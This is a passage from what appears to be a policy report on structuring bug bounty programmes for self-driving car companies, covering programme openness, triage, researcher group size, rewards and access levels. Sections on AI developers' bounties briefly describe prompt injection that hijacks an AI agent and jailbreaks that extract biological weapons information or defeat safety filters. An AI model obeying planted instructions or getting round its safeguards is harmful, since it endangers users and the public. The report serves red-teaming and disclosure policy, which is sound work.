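An open programme doesn't have to reveal any of this material either, because a company can invite the public to report what they find through black-box access and give source code or model weights only to a chosen few. The need to protect secrets is therefore a good reason to keep white-box access private, but a weak reason to reject a public programme without it. Uber went further when it opened its bounty in 2016, publishing what it called a "treasure map" of the architecture of its websites and apps to help researchers find flaws. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told Hackett that this transparency was close to unprecedented. Uber's example offers only limited support for openness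 about a driving stack, since a company can usually repair a website faster than it can retrain and release a driving model.

Some companies don't disclose that they run a private programme. Outsiders had long suspected that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a private bounty, and an AWS engineer confirmed it while presenting the company's unpaid disclosure programme, according to The Stack's *AWS launches vulnerability disclosure program no public bug bounty*. Hiding a programme does little to protect the product, since attackers don't need to know about a bounty to look for flaws. It can also leave honest finders unsure where to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI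 and Anthropic, and they believe this confusion contributes to people posting jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, on social media. Their work did not cover carmakers, but someone who films a robotaxi running a red light could easily post the clip online because they don't know where to report it. Whether its bounty is open or private, a company should publish an address where anyone can send unpaid reports.

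### Scarce test vehicles

A company can give thousands of people access to a test website, but not to a test car. GM lent hardware to its invited researchers, but doing so for everyone who signs up to a public programme would be impractical. GM did not give scarcity as its reason for keeping the group small, so this argument is an inference from the cost of vehicles, tracks and staff.

Many tests don't need a company vehicle, however. Researchers can examine phone apps and booking servers with their own equipment. Owners of consumer cars can test their own vehicles, and Tesla's registration system relies on this. Other tests need only the car's electronics on a bench, as at Pwn2Own Automotive.

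A company with limited track time also has to decide who gets it, but it can do so openly. It could let anyone submit a test plan or a simulation result, then offer track time to the people with the most promising ones. Researchers would compete on the quality of their ideas, and the company would hear from people it had never thought to invite. The argument for a private programme is strongest for robotaxis, because researchers may have no way to get a working car except from the operator.

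### The cost of sorting reports

Companies are most open about the work triage requires. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that a round of testing was invite-only "so we can respond to submissions with timely feedback". The code-hosting service GitHub made a larger change in July 2026, after its queue of reports had grown. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) attributes the growth to new researchers and to existing ones working faster, and says the company wanted to reduce the number of low-effort and AI-generated reports.

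GitHub now runs two bug bounty schemes that pay different rates. Anyone can report to the public one, while the private "VIP" scheme is for people who have already found serious flaws. The new rates apply to reports made from 27 July 2026.

| Severity | Public scheme | Private VIP scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

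GitHub moved its top bug bounty rewards to a VIP scheme and cut public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It had previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. A researcher qualifies for the VIP scheme with one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. In the public scheme, HackerOne allows up to four initial submissions from a researcher whose record does not yet meet the required standard.

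*GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) presented the split as a response to that flood, but the private scheme already existed. GitHub (2023) described a VIP programme that had run for five years and whose entry requirements included at least $20,000 in earnings. The 2026 change made the scheme permanent, simplified the entry rules and moved the best rewards into it. GitHub's announcement doesn't include the number of reports or the share written with AI, so it's hard to judge how much of the problem AI caused.

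A company can keep or raise its public rewards even if its queue of reports is growing. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI also pays extra for high-quality reports and to researchers who keep finding flaws. Like GitHub, it is trying to reward quality, but within an open programme. OpenAI's engineers also use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, so it may be able to handle a large number of reports more easily than a company without such tools. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that AI can speed up writing fixes but add to the work of checking reports.

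#### Whether the flood would reach a car programme

A language model can write a plausible report about a website in seconds, but it can't drive a test car. If a company accepts only findings that come with logs from a registered vehicle, it should receive far fewer worthless reports than GitHub did. GitHub's reason for closing its best-paid scheme therefore applies less to testing that needs hardware.

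Receiving fewer reports saves less work than it seems to, because each report on a driving system takes longer to check. In an invented example, a website team receives 1,000 reports and spends half an hour on each, while a driving team receives 50 and spends ten hours reproducing each one in a simulator or on a track. Both teams need 500 hours, so a company can't judge the work of triage from the number of reports alone.

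Some reports about self-driving cars also require no hardware from the sender. Passengers and passers-by can film odd manoeuvres, and AI tools can fabricate a convincing clip. A bounty for video of bad driving could attract a flood of reports even larger than GitHub's, with little in each for staff to check. The operator could compare a clip with the car's logs, but staff would first have to find the right car and moment.

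Simulation lies between these cases. If a company opened a simulator to the public, people could use AI agents to generate thousands of scenarios in which the car crashes. Staff could not read them all, but a computer could replay each scenario, discard those that fail to reproduce and group the rest by cause. A company with such a filter has much less need to limit who takes part. GitHub's earlier tightening followed the same principle on a smaller scale when *Raising the bar* asked newcomers to prepare a working proof of concept before submitting.

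### How AI developers have chosen

AI developers are a closer comparison for a self-driving company than GitHub is, because they also pay for reports of a model behaving badly when nobody has broken into a computer. OpenAI at first excluded such reports from its bounty, arguing in 2023 that model safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The same objection applies to many driving failures and input attacks.

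On 25 March 2026, OpenAI nevertheless opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for some of these problems. It runs alongside the company's security programme, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by then (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). The new programme covers prompt injection, in which a third party plants text, for example on a web page, that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful. OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. It considers paying for flaws outside its listed categories only if they lead directly to user harm and discrete steps would fix them.

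Prompt injection is similar to altering a road sign, because in both cases an attacker puts something misleading where the system will read it and act on it. OpenAI's rule is therefore a useful precedent for a bounty on input attacks, because it replaces "the model made a mistake" with a threshold that staff can check. The stop-sign attacks changed the simulated car's driving very little, so a self-driving company would have to apply its threshold to the car's movement rather than the detector's output, and state the speed, light and weather.

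OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of its public programme and runs separate campaigns for certain harms. In April 2026 it began a bounty for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, inviting a vetted list of people and letting anyone else apply. A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI later extended the bounty to GPT-5.6, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and accepted applications on a rolling basis (OpenAI, *Bio bug bounty*, 2026). From 28 July 2026 only GPT-5.6 was in scope.

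Anthropic also selects its testers. It started its model safety bounty by invitation and planned to open it more widely once it had refined its processes, according to its *Model safety bug bounty*. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reported that 183 participants in one early round spent an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat Anthropic's filters. The round announced in 2025 closed that May, and Anthropic moved its participants to a successor.

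Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is now continuous but still isn't public. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and gives accepted researchers free access to a model with its current filters. They must sign a confidentiality agreement, but they may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part. Because anyone may apply, it is a registered programme in the sense used here, despite the invitations, and so is OpenAI's biological bounty.

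Amazon's bounty for Nova, its family of AI models, is closer to a true private programme. Amazon launched it in November 2025 with an event in Austin for professional researchers and university teams. It offers $200 to $25,000 per finding, on topics including jailbreaks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* noted that invitations let Amazon influence who gets access. Amazon also has a public programme for its AI applications, which had paid more than $55,000 for over 30 confirmed findings by the time the private one launched. Amazon planned to invite more people to the private programme in early 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

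OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic all select who may look for ways to extract information about weapons, though OpenAI and Amazon accept reports of other AI flaws from the public. The likeliest reasons for the restriction are that the findings are sensitive and take work to assess, although Anthropic has publicly given only the second as its reason for using invitations. Lack of equipment isn't a reason, since a researcher needs only a computer and an account. A self-driving company has a similar reason to select the people who develop reliable, easily copied ways to make cars brake or miss a sign. It has an additional reason if they test these methods with real cars, because a car could hit a bystander during a test, a risk that chatbot experiments don't carry.

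Companies can also bring in outsiders without a bounty. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its own teams in using its models to test its defences. A self-driving company that needs a few specialists for several weeks may find it simpler to hire a security firm than to run a private bounty with very few participants.

### Opening in stages

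Uber first invited 200 researchers to a private programme, and they filed about 100 reports over nine months, as Hackett reported. In March 2016 it opened the programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $10,000. Researchers who found several flaws could also earn a bonus of 10 per cent of the average of their earlier rewards, which Uber hoped would persuade people to spend time learning an unfamiliar system.

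The private phase produced about 11 reports a month, or one for every two people invited. At that rate, a small team has time to read every report and find out where its instructions are unclear before the programme opens to the public. The figures don't show how many reports were valid or how many came in after the public launch, so they can't prove that the private phase made the launch go better. The bounty covered Uber's websites and apps, although the company was hiring robotics researchers at the time, so its history is no evidence that a bounty for a self-driving system can move from private to public in the same way.

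GitHub and AWS use the opposite order, taking reports from anyone and then inviting the best contributors into a better-paid private programme. This brings in people the company would never have found by reading CVs, and lets it see their work before giving them special access. It takes more triage work at the start, because the open part of the programme also receives weak reports.

A self-driving company can use both methods. If it has never run a bounty, it makes sense to follow Uber's order for its apps and servers, starting with invited researchers and opening the programme once staff can answer reports on time and fixes reach users without a backlog. For the driving stack, it can first open a simulator to anyone, then invite the people with the best results to a test track. They will have shown they understand how the car drives, which a record of finding website flaws doesn't establish.

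A company that starts with a private phase should set in advance the conditions for opening the programme. Otherwise it can keep finding reasons to wait, and the private phase can last for years.

### Assigning each part of the service

The choice comes down to four questions, which a company can ask in order about each part of the service:

1. **Could the test injure someone or disrupt the live service?** If so, move it to a simulator, recorded data or a bench unit. If it can't be moved, use a private programme at a supervised site.
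2. **Does the company have to lend scarce equipment or reveal secrets?** If so, use a private programme.
3. **Does the company need to know who is testing, or with which car?** It does if researchers use their own vehicles, or if a finding could remain dangerous for months. Use a registered programme.
4. **Can staff check reports as fast as they are likely to arrive?** If so, use a public programme. If not, begin with a private trial and set a date to review it.

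Applied to a typical service, the questions lead to this division:

| Part of the service | Programme | Reason and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, booking servers and phone apps | Public | Tests are low-risk and fixes are quick; run a private trial first if triage is untested |
| Onboard computers in cars that people can buy | Registered | Researchers use their own parked cars or bench units |
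| Onboard computers in robotaxis | Private | The company has to lend the hardware |
| Input attacks in a simulator or on recorded data | Registered | Nobody is at risk, but a working attack may take months to fix |
| Input attacks on moving cars | Private | Tests need a closed track and supervision |
| Driving failures in a simulator | Public | A computer can replay each report; use a private trial until the company has set a threshold for failure |
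| Map updates and remote assistance | Private | A mistake could affect the live fleet, so researchers need an isolated copy |
| Source code, model weights and full maps | Private | The company has to reveal secrets |

This division is a judgement based on the arguments above, not an industry standard. Waymo's public programme for its websites, Tesla's registered one for its cars and GM's private one for infotainment each fit part of it. The rows on simulated driving are the most speculative, because they depend on a company being willing to build a simulator that outsiders can use without seeing the code behind it.

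Reports of bad driving seen on the street should go to an open, unpaid channel. Paying for these reports would reward people for provoking the cars, and witnesses can usually add little to what the cars' own logs already contain.

Some flaws will involve systems in more than one row of the table. A researcher in the public programme might find that an error in the booking server gives access to the remote-assistance system. The rules should require the researcher to stop there and report it, and the company should pay for the finding even though the second system is outside the public scope. It can then invite the researcher to continue on an isolated copy.

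## Deciding how many researchers to invite and what to pay

Research on ordinary software gives conflicting guidance on how many researchers to invite to a private programme. In one mathematical model, the best group is about half as large as the number of attackers. A study of public programmes found that discoveries rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, which seems to favour inviting as many people as possible. Both results are weaker than they look, and neither is about cars. For a self-driving system, a company probably gains more from a good mix of skills than from a large group.

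### The race against attackers

The recommendation to invite a small group comes from the race model of Gal-Or and colleagues. In the model, a company invites *n* expert researchers to look for a severe flaw that *m* attackers are also trying to find. If everyone works equally hard, each person has a 1/(*n* + *m*) chance of finding it first. Someone who works harder than the average of the others raises that chance by the difference in effort divided by *n* + *m*.

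Let *b* be the bounty, *r* the value to the researcher of the recognition that a severe find brings, and *K* the chance that such a flaw exists. An effort of *a* costs the researcher *ca*²/2, where *c* reflects how hard the work is, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The researcher works harder until the expected gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

*K*(*b* + *r*)/(*n* + *m*) = *ca*

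Each researcher's effort is therefore *a* = *K*(*b* + *r*)/[*c*(*n* + *m*)]. An extra entrant increases *n* + *m*, so working harder improves each person's chances by less, and everyone works less. With ten attackers, increasing the number of researchers from five to 15 cuts each researcher's effort by 40 per cent. Their combined effort still rises by 80 per cent because there are three times as many of them.

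To find the best group size, Gal-Or and colleagues look at the extra profit a company makes by paying bounties. If the bounty and the number of attackers stay fixed, the gain from severe flaws is proportional to

*n*/[(*n* + *m*)²(*n* + *m* − 1)]

This gain rises at first, as more people respond to the bounty, and then falls, as each of them responds less. Setting its derivative to zero gives

2*n*² + (*m* − 1)*n* − *m*(*m* − 1) = 0

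and the positive solution is

*n* = [√(9*m*² − 10*m* + 1) − (*m* − 1)]/4

The formula gives about half as many researchers as attackers, except when there are very few attackers. For example, it gives about 5 researchers for 10 attackers and 50 for 100. GM's reported group of ten would suit a product with about 20 attackers.

### Weaknesses of the formula

A self-driving company has no good way to estimate *m*. It can count attempts to break into its servers, but it can't count the people who study its cars from the pavement or test sign patterns against a similar model at home. If *m* could be anywhere from 10 to 100, the recommended group could be anywhere from 5 to 50. The formula also fails when there is only one attacker, because it gives a best group size of zero.

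Driving failures don't fit the model, because no attacker is racing the researchers to find them. In the model, someone always finds the flaw, because the researchers' and attackers' chances of finding it first add up to 1. Adding researchers can therefore change only who finds it first. With a driving failure, the company mainly worries that nobody will find it before it causes a crash.

There is a further problem in the calculation itself. An extra researcher takes some of the attackers' chance of winning just by entering the race. At equal effort, the group wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), which always rises with *n*. The derivative that Gal-Or and colleagues use to find the best group size leaves this effect out. If *L* is the company's loss when an attacker wins, the missing term is

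*Km*(*L* − *b*)/(*n* + *m*)²

It is positive whenever the loss is larger than the bounty, so the company's total profit in the model is still rising at the group size the formula recommends.

For example, with ten attackers, a 50 per cent chance that a severe flaw exists, a loss of $200,000 and a bounty of $56,000, the formula recommends five researchers. But at that group size, the missing term adds about $3,200 of expected profit for each extra researcher. The formula gives the group size at which bounty money has the most effect on effort, which can be smaller than the size that best protects the company.

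In the model, an extra person adds no cost, so a practical limit has to come from costs outside it, such as test hardware, supervision and triage. Gal-Or and colleagues note that if these costs grow with participation, the case for a small group becomes stronger. Despite the error, they are still right that people have less reason to work hard in a crowded contest, but a company shouldn't use the formula to set the number of invitations.

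### What happens when more people take part

The evidence for large groups comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), a study of 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The study found that the number of discoveries in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers as another had about 2.14 times as many discoveries.

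This comparison is between programmes, so it doesn't show what happens when one programme adds researchers. Suppose a large social network has 500 researchers and a small online shop has 20. The network probably has more software, and so more flaws to find. It probably also pays more and is better known, which attracts more researchers. Adding 480 researchers to the shop's programme would not give the shop as many flaws as the network. Causation can also run the other way, when researchers join a programme because they hear its flaws are easy to find.

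How Maillart and colleagues collected their data may also have affected the result. They worked from records of rewards, so a person who searched for weeks and found nothing probably doesn't appear. If every researcher in the data has at least one discovery, discoveries are bound to rise with the number of researchers, and an exponent close to 1 is much less surprising.

Better evidence comes from following the same market or the same programmes as the number of researchers changes. An article from CEPR, a network of economists, describes one such test, using Bugcrowd data from the Covid pandemic. In the spring of 2020 many more researchers became active on the platform, probably because they had lost work or were on leave, while the number of programmes grew only slightly faster than before. Valid reports increased sharply, but most of the additional ones were duplicates. Only one valid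 report in six earned money, compared with just over one in three in 2019 and 2021.

The newcomers in 2020 decided for themselves to join, so a company that picks its extra researchers carefully might see fewer duplicates. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that discoveries will grow in proportion to the number of researchers. A researcher's chance of being paid for good work also roughly halved, which fits the race model's prediction that adding researchers weakens each one's incentive.

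*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) used a larger set of Bugcrowd data, with more than 480,000 submissions from 2012 to mid-2021. It compared 86 programmes that went from private to public with programmes that did not switch. Participation and reports surged when a programme opened. The surge faded, but these programmes still did better than they would have if they had stayed private. Programmes that switched later in their lives gained more.

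More researchers can therefore help an individual programme, especially one that has gone stale. But a company can't use the study to predict what ten more invitations would achieve, because opening to the public lets in strangers of every skill level. Companies also chose when to open, and may have done so when they were ready to promote the programme or had something new to test.

The same data suggest that a company should think more about whom it invites. Zrahia and colleagues found that private programmes were more likely to receive unique discoveries and less likely to receive duplicates or invalid reports. Of the 31,754 people who had ever submitted a report on the platform, only 17.5 per cent had earned any money. The top 100, about 0.3 per cent of them, had earned 44 per cent of the money. A private programme that attracts a few of those top researchers may do better than one that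 invites hundreds of average participants.

### How skill and overlap affect coverage

A simple formula shows why skill can matter more than numbers. Suppose each of *n* researchers has an independent chance *p* of finding a particular flaw. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is the same for every flaw, this is also the programme's expected coverage, the share of existing flaws that it finds. Ten well-equipped researchers with *p* = 0.2 would find a given flaw 89 per cent of the time. Ten researchers with *p* = 0.02, perhaps because they have only filmed the car from the street, would find it 18 per cent of the time. The programme would need about 111 of them to match the well-equipped ten.

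The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as the group grows, but in the race model each person puts in less effort. To combine the two, suppose there are ten attackers and a researcher's chance of finding a flaw is proportional to effort. If *p* is 0.2 in a group of ten, it becomes 4/(*n* + 10) in a group of *n*. The table compares the results, using these invented values.

| Researchers | Coverage if effort stays the same | Coverage if effort falls as the group grows | Valid reports that are first, if effort stays the same |
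|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 79% | 67% |
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 25% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 96% | 12% |

On these assumptions, a larger group still finds more, but the loss of effort makes the gains level off sooner. Doubling the group from 20 to 40 adds only about two percentage points of coverage. Larger groups are also worse for the researchers. As the last column shows, more than half of all valid reports are duplicates in a group of ten, and almost nine in ten are in a group of 40.

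#### When everyone misses the same flaws

All these figures assume that any researcher could find any flaw. But ten experts in breaking into onboard computers might never notice that the planner handles a cyclist badly. If half the flaws lie outside the group's shared skills, the ten researchers would still find 89 per cent of the other half, which is about 45 per cent of the total.

Inviting ten more people with the same skills would raise coverage only to 49 per cent, while replacing five of the original ten with people who can find the other half of the flaws would raise it to 67 per cent. With the replacements, each person would also have fewer direct competitors, so 67 per cent of valid reports would be the first to report a flaw, instead of 45 per cent.

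Researchers with different backgrounds can still duplicate each other's work. If they all use the same AI model to search for flaws, they may all report the flaws it finds easily and overlook those it misses. Anthropic's report that AI is making rediscovery more common supports this concern. A company choosing between two equally good candidates should ask how they work as well as what they know.

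#### Rediscovery in web browsers

Bug reports for web browsers give some idea of how often real researchers find the same flaws. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues examined 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They counted a rediscovery when a different person reported a flaw already in the records.

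| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovered flaws in stable releases | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Rediscovered flaws in development releases | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters, stable releases | 1,297 | 413 |
| Outside reporters, development releases | 198 | 285 |

About nine in ten flaws in the stable releases, the versions most people use, had only one recorded finder. Quick fixes explain some of this, because developers patched a fifth of the flaws within five days, and a patched flaw is hard to rediscover. But hundreds of people were looking at each browser, so the low rediscovery rates also suggest that many flaws are difficult to find.

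Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, then fell quickly and levelled off into a long tail. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited pool of flaws is quick and easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. So *p* varies a good deal from flaw to flaw. If half the flaws have *p* = 0.2 and half have *p* = 0.02, ten researchers will find about 54 per cent of them, and nearly all their duplicates will concern the easy half. A burst of duplicates in the first week of a private programme is therefore poor evidence that the group has found most of the flaws.

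Outside researchers also found different kinds of flaws from those the browsers' own teams found. In Chromium, errors in handling blocks of memory made up 32.5 per cent of internal reports, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. This difference supports paying outsiders, who would add little if they only repeated the internal team's work.

Neither group's reports matched the flaws that attackers exploited. In Firefox, the component that attackers exploited most often, XPConnect, was relatively rare in outside reports. Atefi and colleagues identified only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so the details may not generalise. Still, a company can't assume that researchers will look in the most dangerous places without prompting. It may have to invite people who know those places or pay extra for flaws found there.

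### Setting the bounty

The race model also contains a rule for how much to pay. Let *W* be what an attacker gains from exploiting a severe flaw, and assume for simplicity that researchers and attackers face the same cost of effort, *c*. The bounty that maximises the company's profit is then

*b* = ½(*L* + *W* − *r*) − *c*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)/(2*mK*)

The first part raises the bounty by 50 cents for every extra dollar that the company would lose or the attacker would gain, and lowers it by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of recognition. The second part reduces the bounty when effort is expensive, when a severe flaw is unlikely to exist, or when many researchers are competing, because a dollar then buys less extra effort.

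The earlier example has five researchers, ten attackers, a loss of $200,000 and *K* = 0.5. With a gain of $100,000 for the attacker, recognition worth $20,000 and a *c* of $4,000, the best bounty is $56,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Best bounty | Bounty plus recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | $56,000 | $76,000 |
| Recognition worth $40,000 | $46,000 | $86,000 |
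| No recognition | $66,000 | $66,000 |
| Six researchers instead of five | $44,000 | $64,000 |
| Attackers gain nothing | $6,000 | $26,000 |

Recognition can replace some of the cash. If a researcher may tell future employers about a severe find, the company can pay less and the researcher still benefits more overall. A confidentiality agreement that forbids any mention of the work removes that benefit. In the example, strict secrecy raises the best bounty by $10,000 but still leaves the researcher with less in total, and so with less reason to work hard. A company that can't allow publication can at least write references or let people say they took part.

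The last row of the table shows a weakness of the rule for self-driving cars. A prankster who makes a robotaxi brake hard may gain only amusement. The model treats such a person as a competitor who will make little effort, and so cuts the bounty to $6,000, even though the company's possible loss is unchanged. But sticking a patch on a sign takes little effort. The formula also counts only the company's own loss, whereas an accident would harm passengers and bystanders too. A company using the rule should include those harms in *L* and treat the result as a minimum for flaws that could injure someone.

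In the model, the bounty for a less severe flaw is proportional to the loss the company would suffer if users found it first. The model assumes that experts earn recognition only for finding severe flaws and mostly ignore the rest. This reasonably describes some professional bounty hunters, but a graduate student who studies lidar may value a paper more than either payment.

#### What higher rewards bought Google

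In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme, which also covers Waymo's websites, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for the least sensitive targets unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. The data covered 957 bugs reported by 487 researchers.

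The average number of bugs per month rose by about 37 per cent, from 35 to 48, while the average payment per bug rose by 177 per cent, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of about 0.21, so a 1 per cent rise in pay went with a rise of about 0.2 per cent in bugs. On these averages, Google's monthly spending on bounties rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of about $11,500 for each additional bug.

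That would be a poor bargain if all bugs were equally valuable, but the mix changed as well.

| Kind of bug | Estimated elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Most sensitive targets | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Reports of exceptional merit rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Researchers also reported three more bugs a month in the most sensitive targets, where the top reward had risen most. The elasticity estimate for these targets is too imprecise to rely on, but the response was clearly strong. The number of bugs that Google's staff rated as severe rose only about as much, proportionally, as the number of bugs overall. Higher pay therefore seems to have moved researchers towards the targets and the quality of report that Google was paying for,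 without having the same effect on every measure of importance.

The evidence that the new rewards caused these changes is strongest for the most sensitive targets. The total number of bugs showed no statistically significant jump in July 2024. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which had gained their own programme that October, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases for sensitive targets and exceptional reports remained. Two other Google programmes that had not raised their posted rewards showed no significant change in any type of bug.

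Existing researchers did much of the extra high-value work. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of those who joined after the increase were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to pay, while people who come across a bug during ordinary use need only enough money to make reporting it worth their time.

Raising bounties alone can give a private programme only part of this benefit. Higher bounties may persuade researchers already in the programme to work harder or choose more valuable targets, but talented researchers who haven't been invited can't respond to them. A company that raises its private rewards should therefore recruit at the same time and tell suitable candidates what it pays.

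The study deliberately ends in 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs became widespread. These tools may have changed how many reports a given reward attracts. A company with a driving stack should probably still raise pay only for the flaws it most needs to know about, because an across-the-board increase would mostly raise what it pays for reports it would have received anyway.

#### Paying for time as well as results

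An invited researcher may need weeks to learn how a driving stack works before finding any flaws. In the coverage example, a researcher in a group of ten is the first to report only 45 per cent of the valid flaws they find, so a $20,000 bounty is worth about $8,900 to them per valid flaw found. If the group grew to 20 and everyone worked just as hard, the company would have to raise the bounty to about $36,000 to keep it worth the same to each researcher.

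A fixed fee for an agreed period of work would reduce the risk to researchers. Google already gives occasional grants to some of its best researchers in addition to bounties. A self-driving company could pay a fee for the learning period and the written record of what each person tested, then add bounties for valid flaws. The fee should not depend on finding anything, since a careful search of the planner that turns up nothing is still useful. If the company paid only a fee, researchers would have little reason to continue once they had done the agreed minimum.

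The company also has to consider its candidates' alternatives. A single price list is unlikely to attract both people who can break into an onboard computer and specialists in lidar or motion planning. The first group can compete for Tesla's bounties, which pay up to $100,000 for a critical attack on its vehicles. The specialists may have no comparable bounty, but they can earn a good salary elsewhere.

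### Choosing and renewing the group

A company should decide what kinds of flaws it wants to find before it decides how many researchers to invite. The table lists suggested invitees for each part of the system.

| What the company wants to test | People to invite |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Specialists in optics, lidar, radar and satellite positioning |
| Detection and tracking | Machine-learning researchers who study input attacks |
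| Prediction and planning | Robotics researchers and people who design driving scenarios |
| Onboard computers and their networks | Embedded-systems and automotive hackers |
| Maps and remote assistance | Network-security specialists who know how fleets operate |

About five people for each area is a reasonable starting point. If each has a 0.2 chance of finding a given flaw, five will find 67 per cent of the flaws in their area. A company that tests two or three areas at once would invite 10 to 15 people. Some should have skills in more than one area, because errors can spread from one part of the stack to another.

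The company can decide whether to invite another researcher by comparing the cost with the number of new flaws that person is likely to find. Suppose an area contains 20 flaws that researchers with the right skills could find, and each researcher has a 20% chance of finding any given one (*p* = 0.2). The first researcher finds four on average, the fifth adds 1.6 that the others missed, and the tenth adds 0.5. If a new flaw is worth $50,000 to the company after paying the bounty, and each extra researcher costs $30,000 to equip and supervise, the ninth is just worth inviting and the tenth is not.

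The company won't know the number of flaws or the value of *p* at the start. It can roughly estimate *p* by checking how many already known flaws each researcher finds independently, and it can track how many new flaws researchers report as the group grows. If the newest members mostly report duplicates, the company should look for researchers with different skills before inviting more of the same kind. This method has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of the number of attackers.

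#### How often to bring in new people

Even a good group becomes less productive over time. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined in proportion to 1/*t*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, the rate in the tenth week would be about 40 per cent of the rate in the first. Competition adds to the decline, as each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. Zrahia and colleagues also found that private programmes became less active as they aged.

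Maillart and colleagues argue that each researcher has particular skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can reveal. They therefore recommend recruiting new people instead of working harder to keep researchers who have done well before. The coverage example supports this advice. If ten researchers can reach only half the flaws, a second round with the same people raises total coverage from 45 to 49 per cent, while a round with ten people who have the missing skills raises it to 89 per cent.

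However, there are good reasons not to replace everyone. Researchers can start testing a website within hours, but someone who has spent a month learning a driving stack knows things a replacement would have to learn from scratch. Google's experience also shows that established researchers can find more valuable bugs when rewards improve. A driving stack also changes with each retraining, so researchers who have stopped finding bugs in one version may find plenty in the next.

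A sensible compromise is to replace about a third of the group at each major release, though the exact share is a matter of judgement, and to keep the people whose knowledge is hardest to find elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing researchers' attention to major changes and temporarily raising rewards for them, which fits this schedule. If a release contains a new planner, for example, the company could invite two or three more planning specialists and pay extra for planner flaws during the first month.

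## Giving researchers the access they need

How many flaws an invited group finds depends on its members' access as well as their skill. Access to a self-driving car comes at five levels: riding in or watching the car, owning or borrowing one, working on a bench copy of its computers, using a simulator with recorded drives, and reading the source code and model weights. These run roughly from what anybody can see to what the company guards most closely. A more closely guarded level is not always more useful, since researchers can learn more about the security of the car's computers from a bench copy than from a whole car, but much less about how the car drives.

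| Access | Flaws within reach | Main cost | What it can expose | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding in or watching the car | Driving failures | Hours of observation | Little that the public can't already see | A ban on provoking cars in traffic |
| Owning or borrowing a car | Input attacks, driving failures, some software vulnerabilities | The car and a closed site | Whatever an owner can extract from it | Closed track, low speeds at first, a safety driver |
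| Bench copy of the computers | Software vulnerabilities | Used parts, or units on loan | Code, models and stored recordings | Supervised lab, wiped data, keys that work nowhere else |
| Simulator with recorded drives | Driving failures, input attacks | Building and running the simulator | Road recordings and the stack's behaviour | Logged remote access, limits on the number of runs |
| Source code and model weights | All three kinds, often with their causes | Expert time and supervision | The company's main technical secrets | Company machines, one module at a time, an end date |

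### Riding in or watching the car

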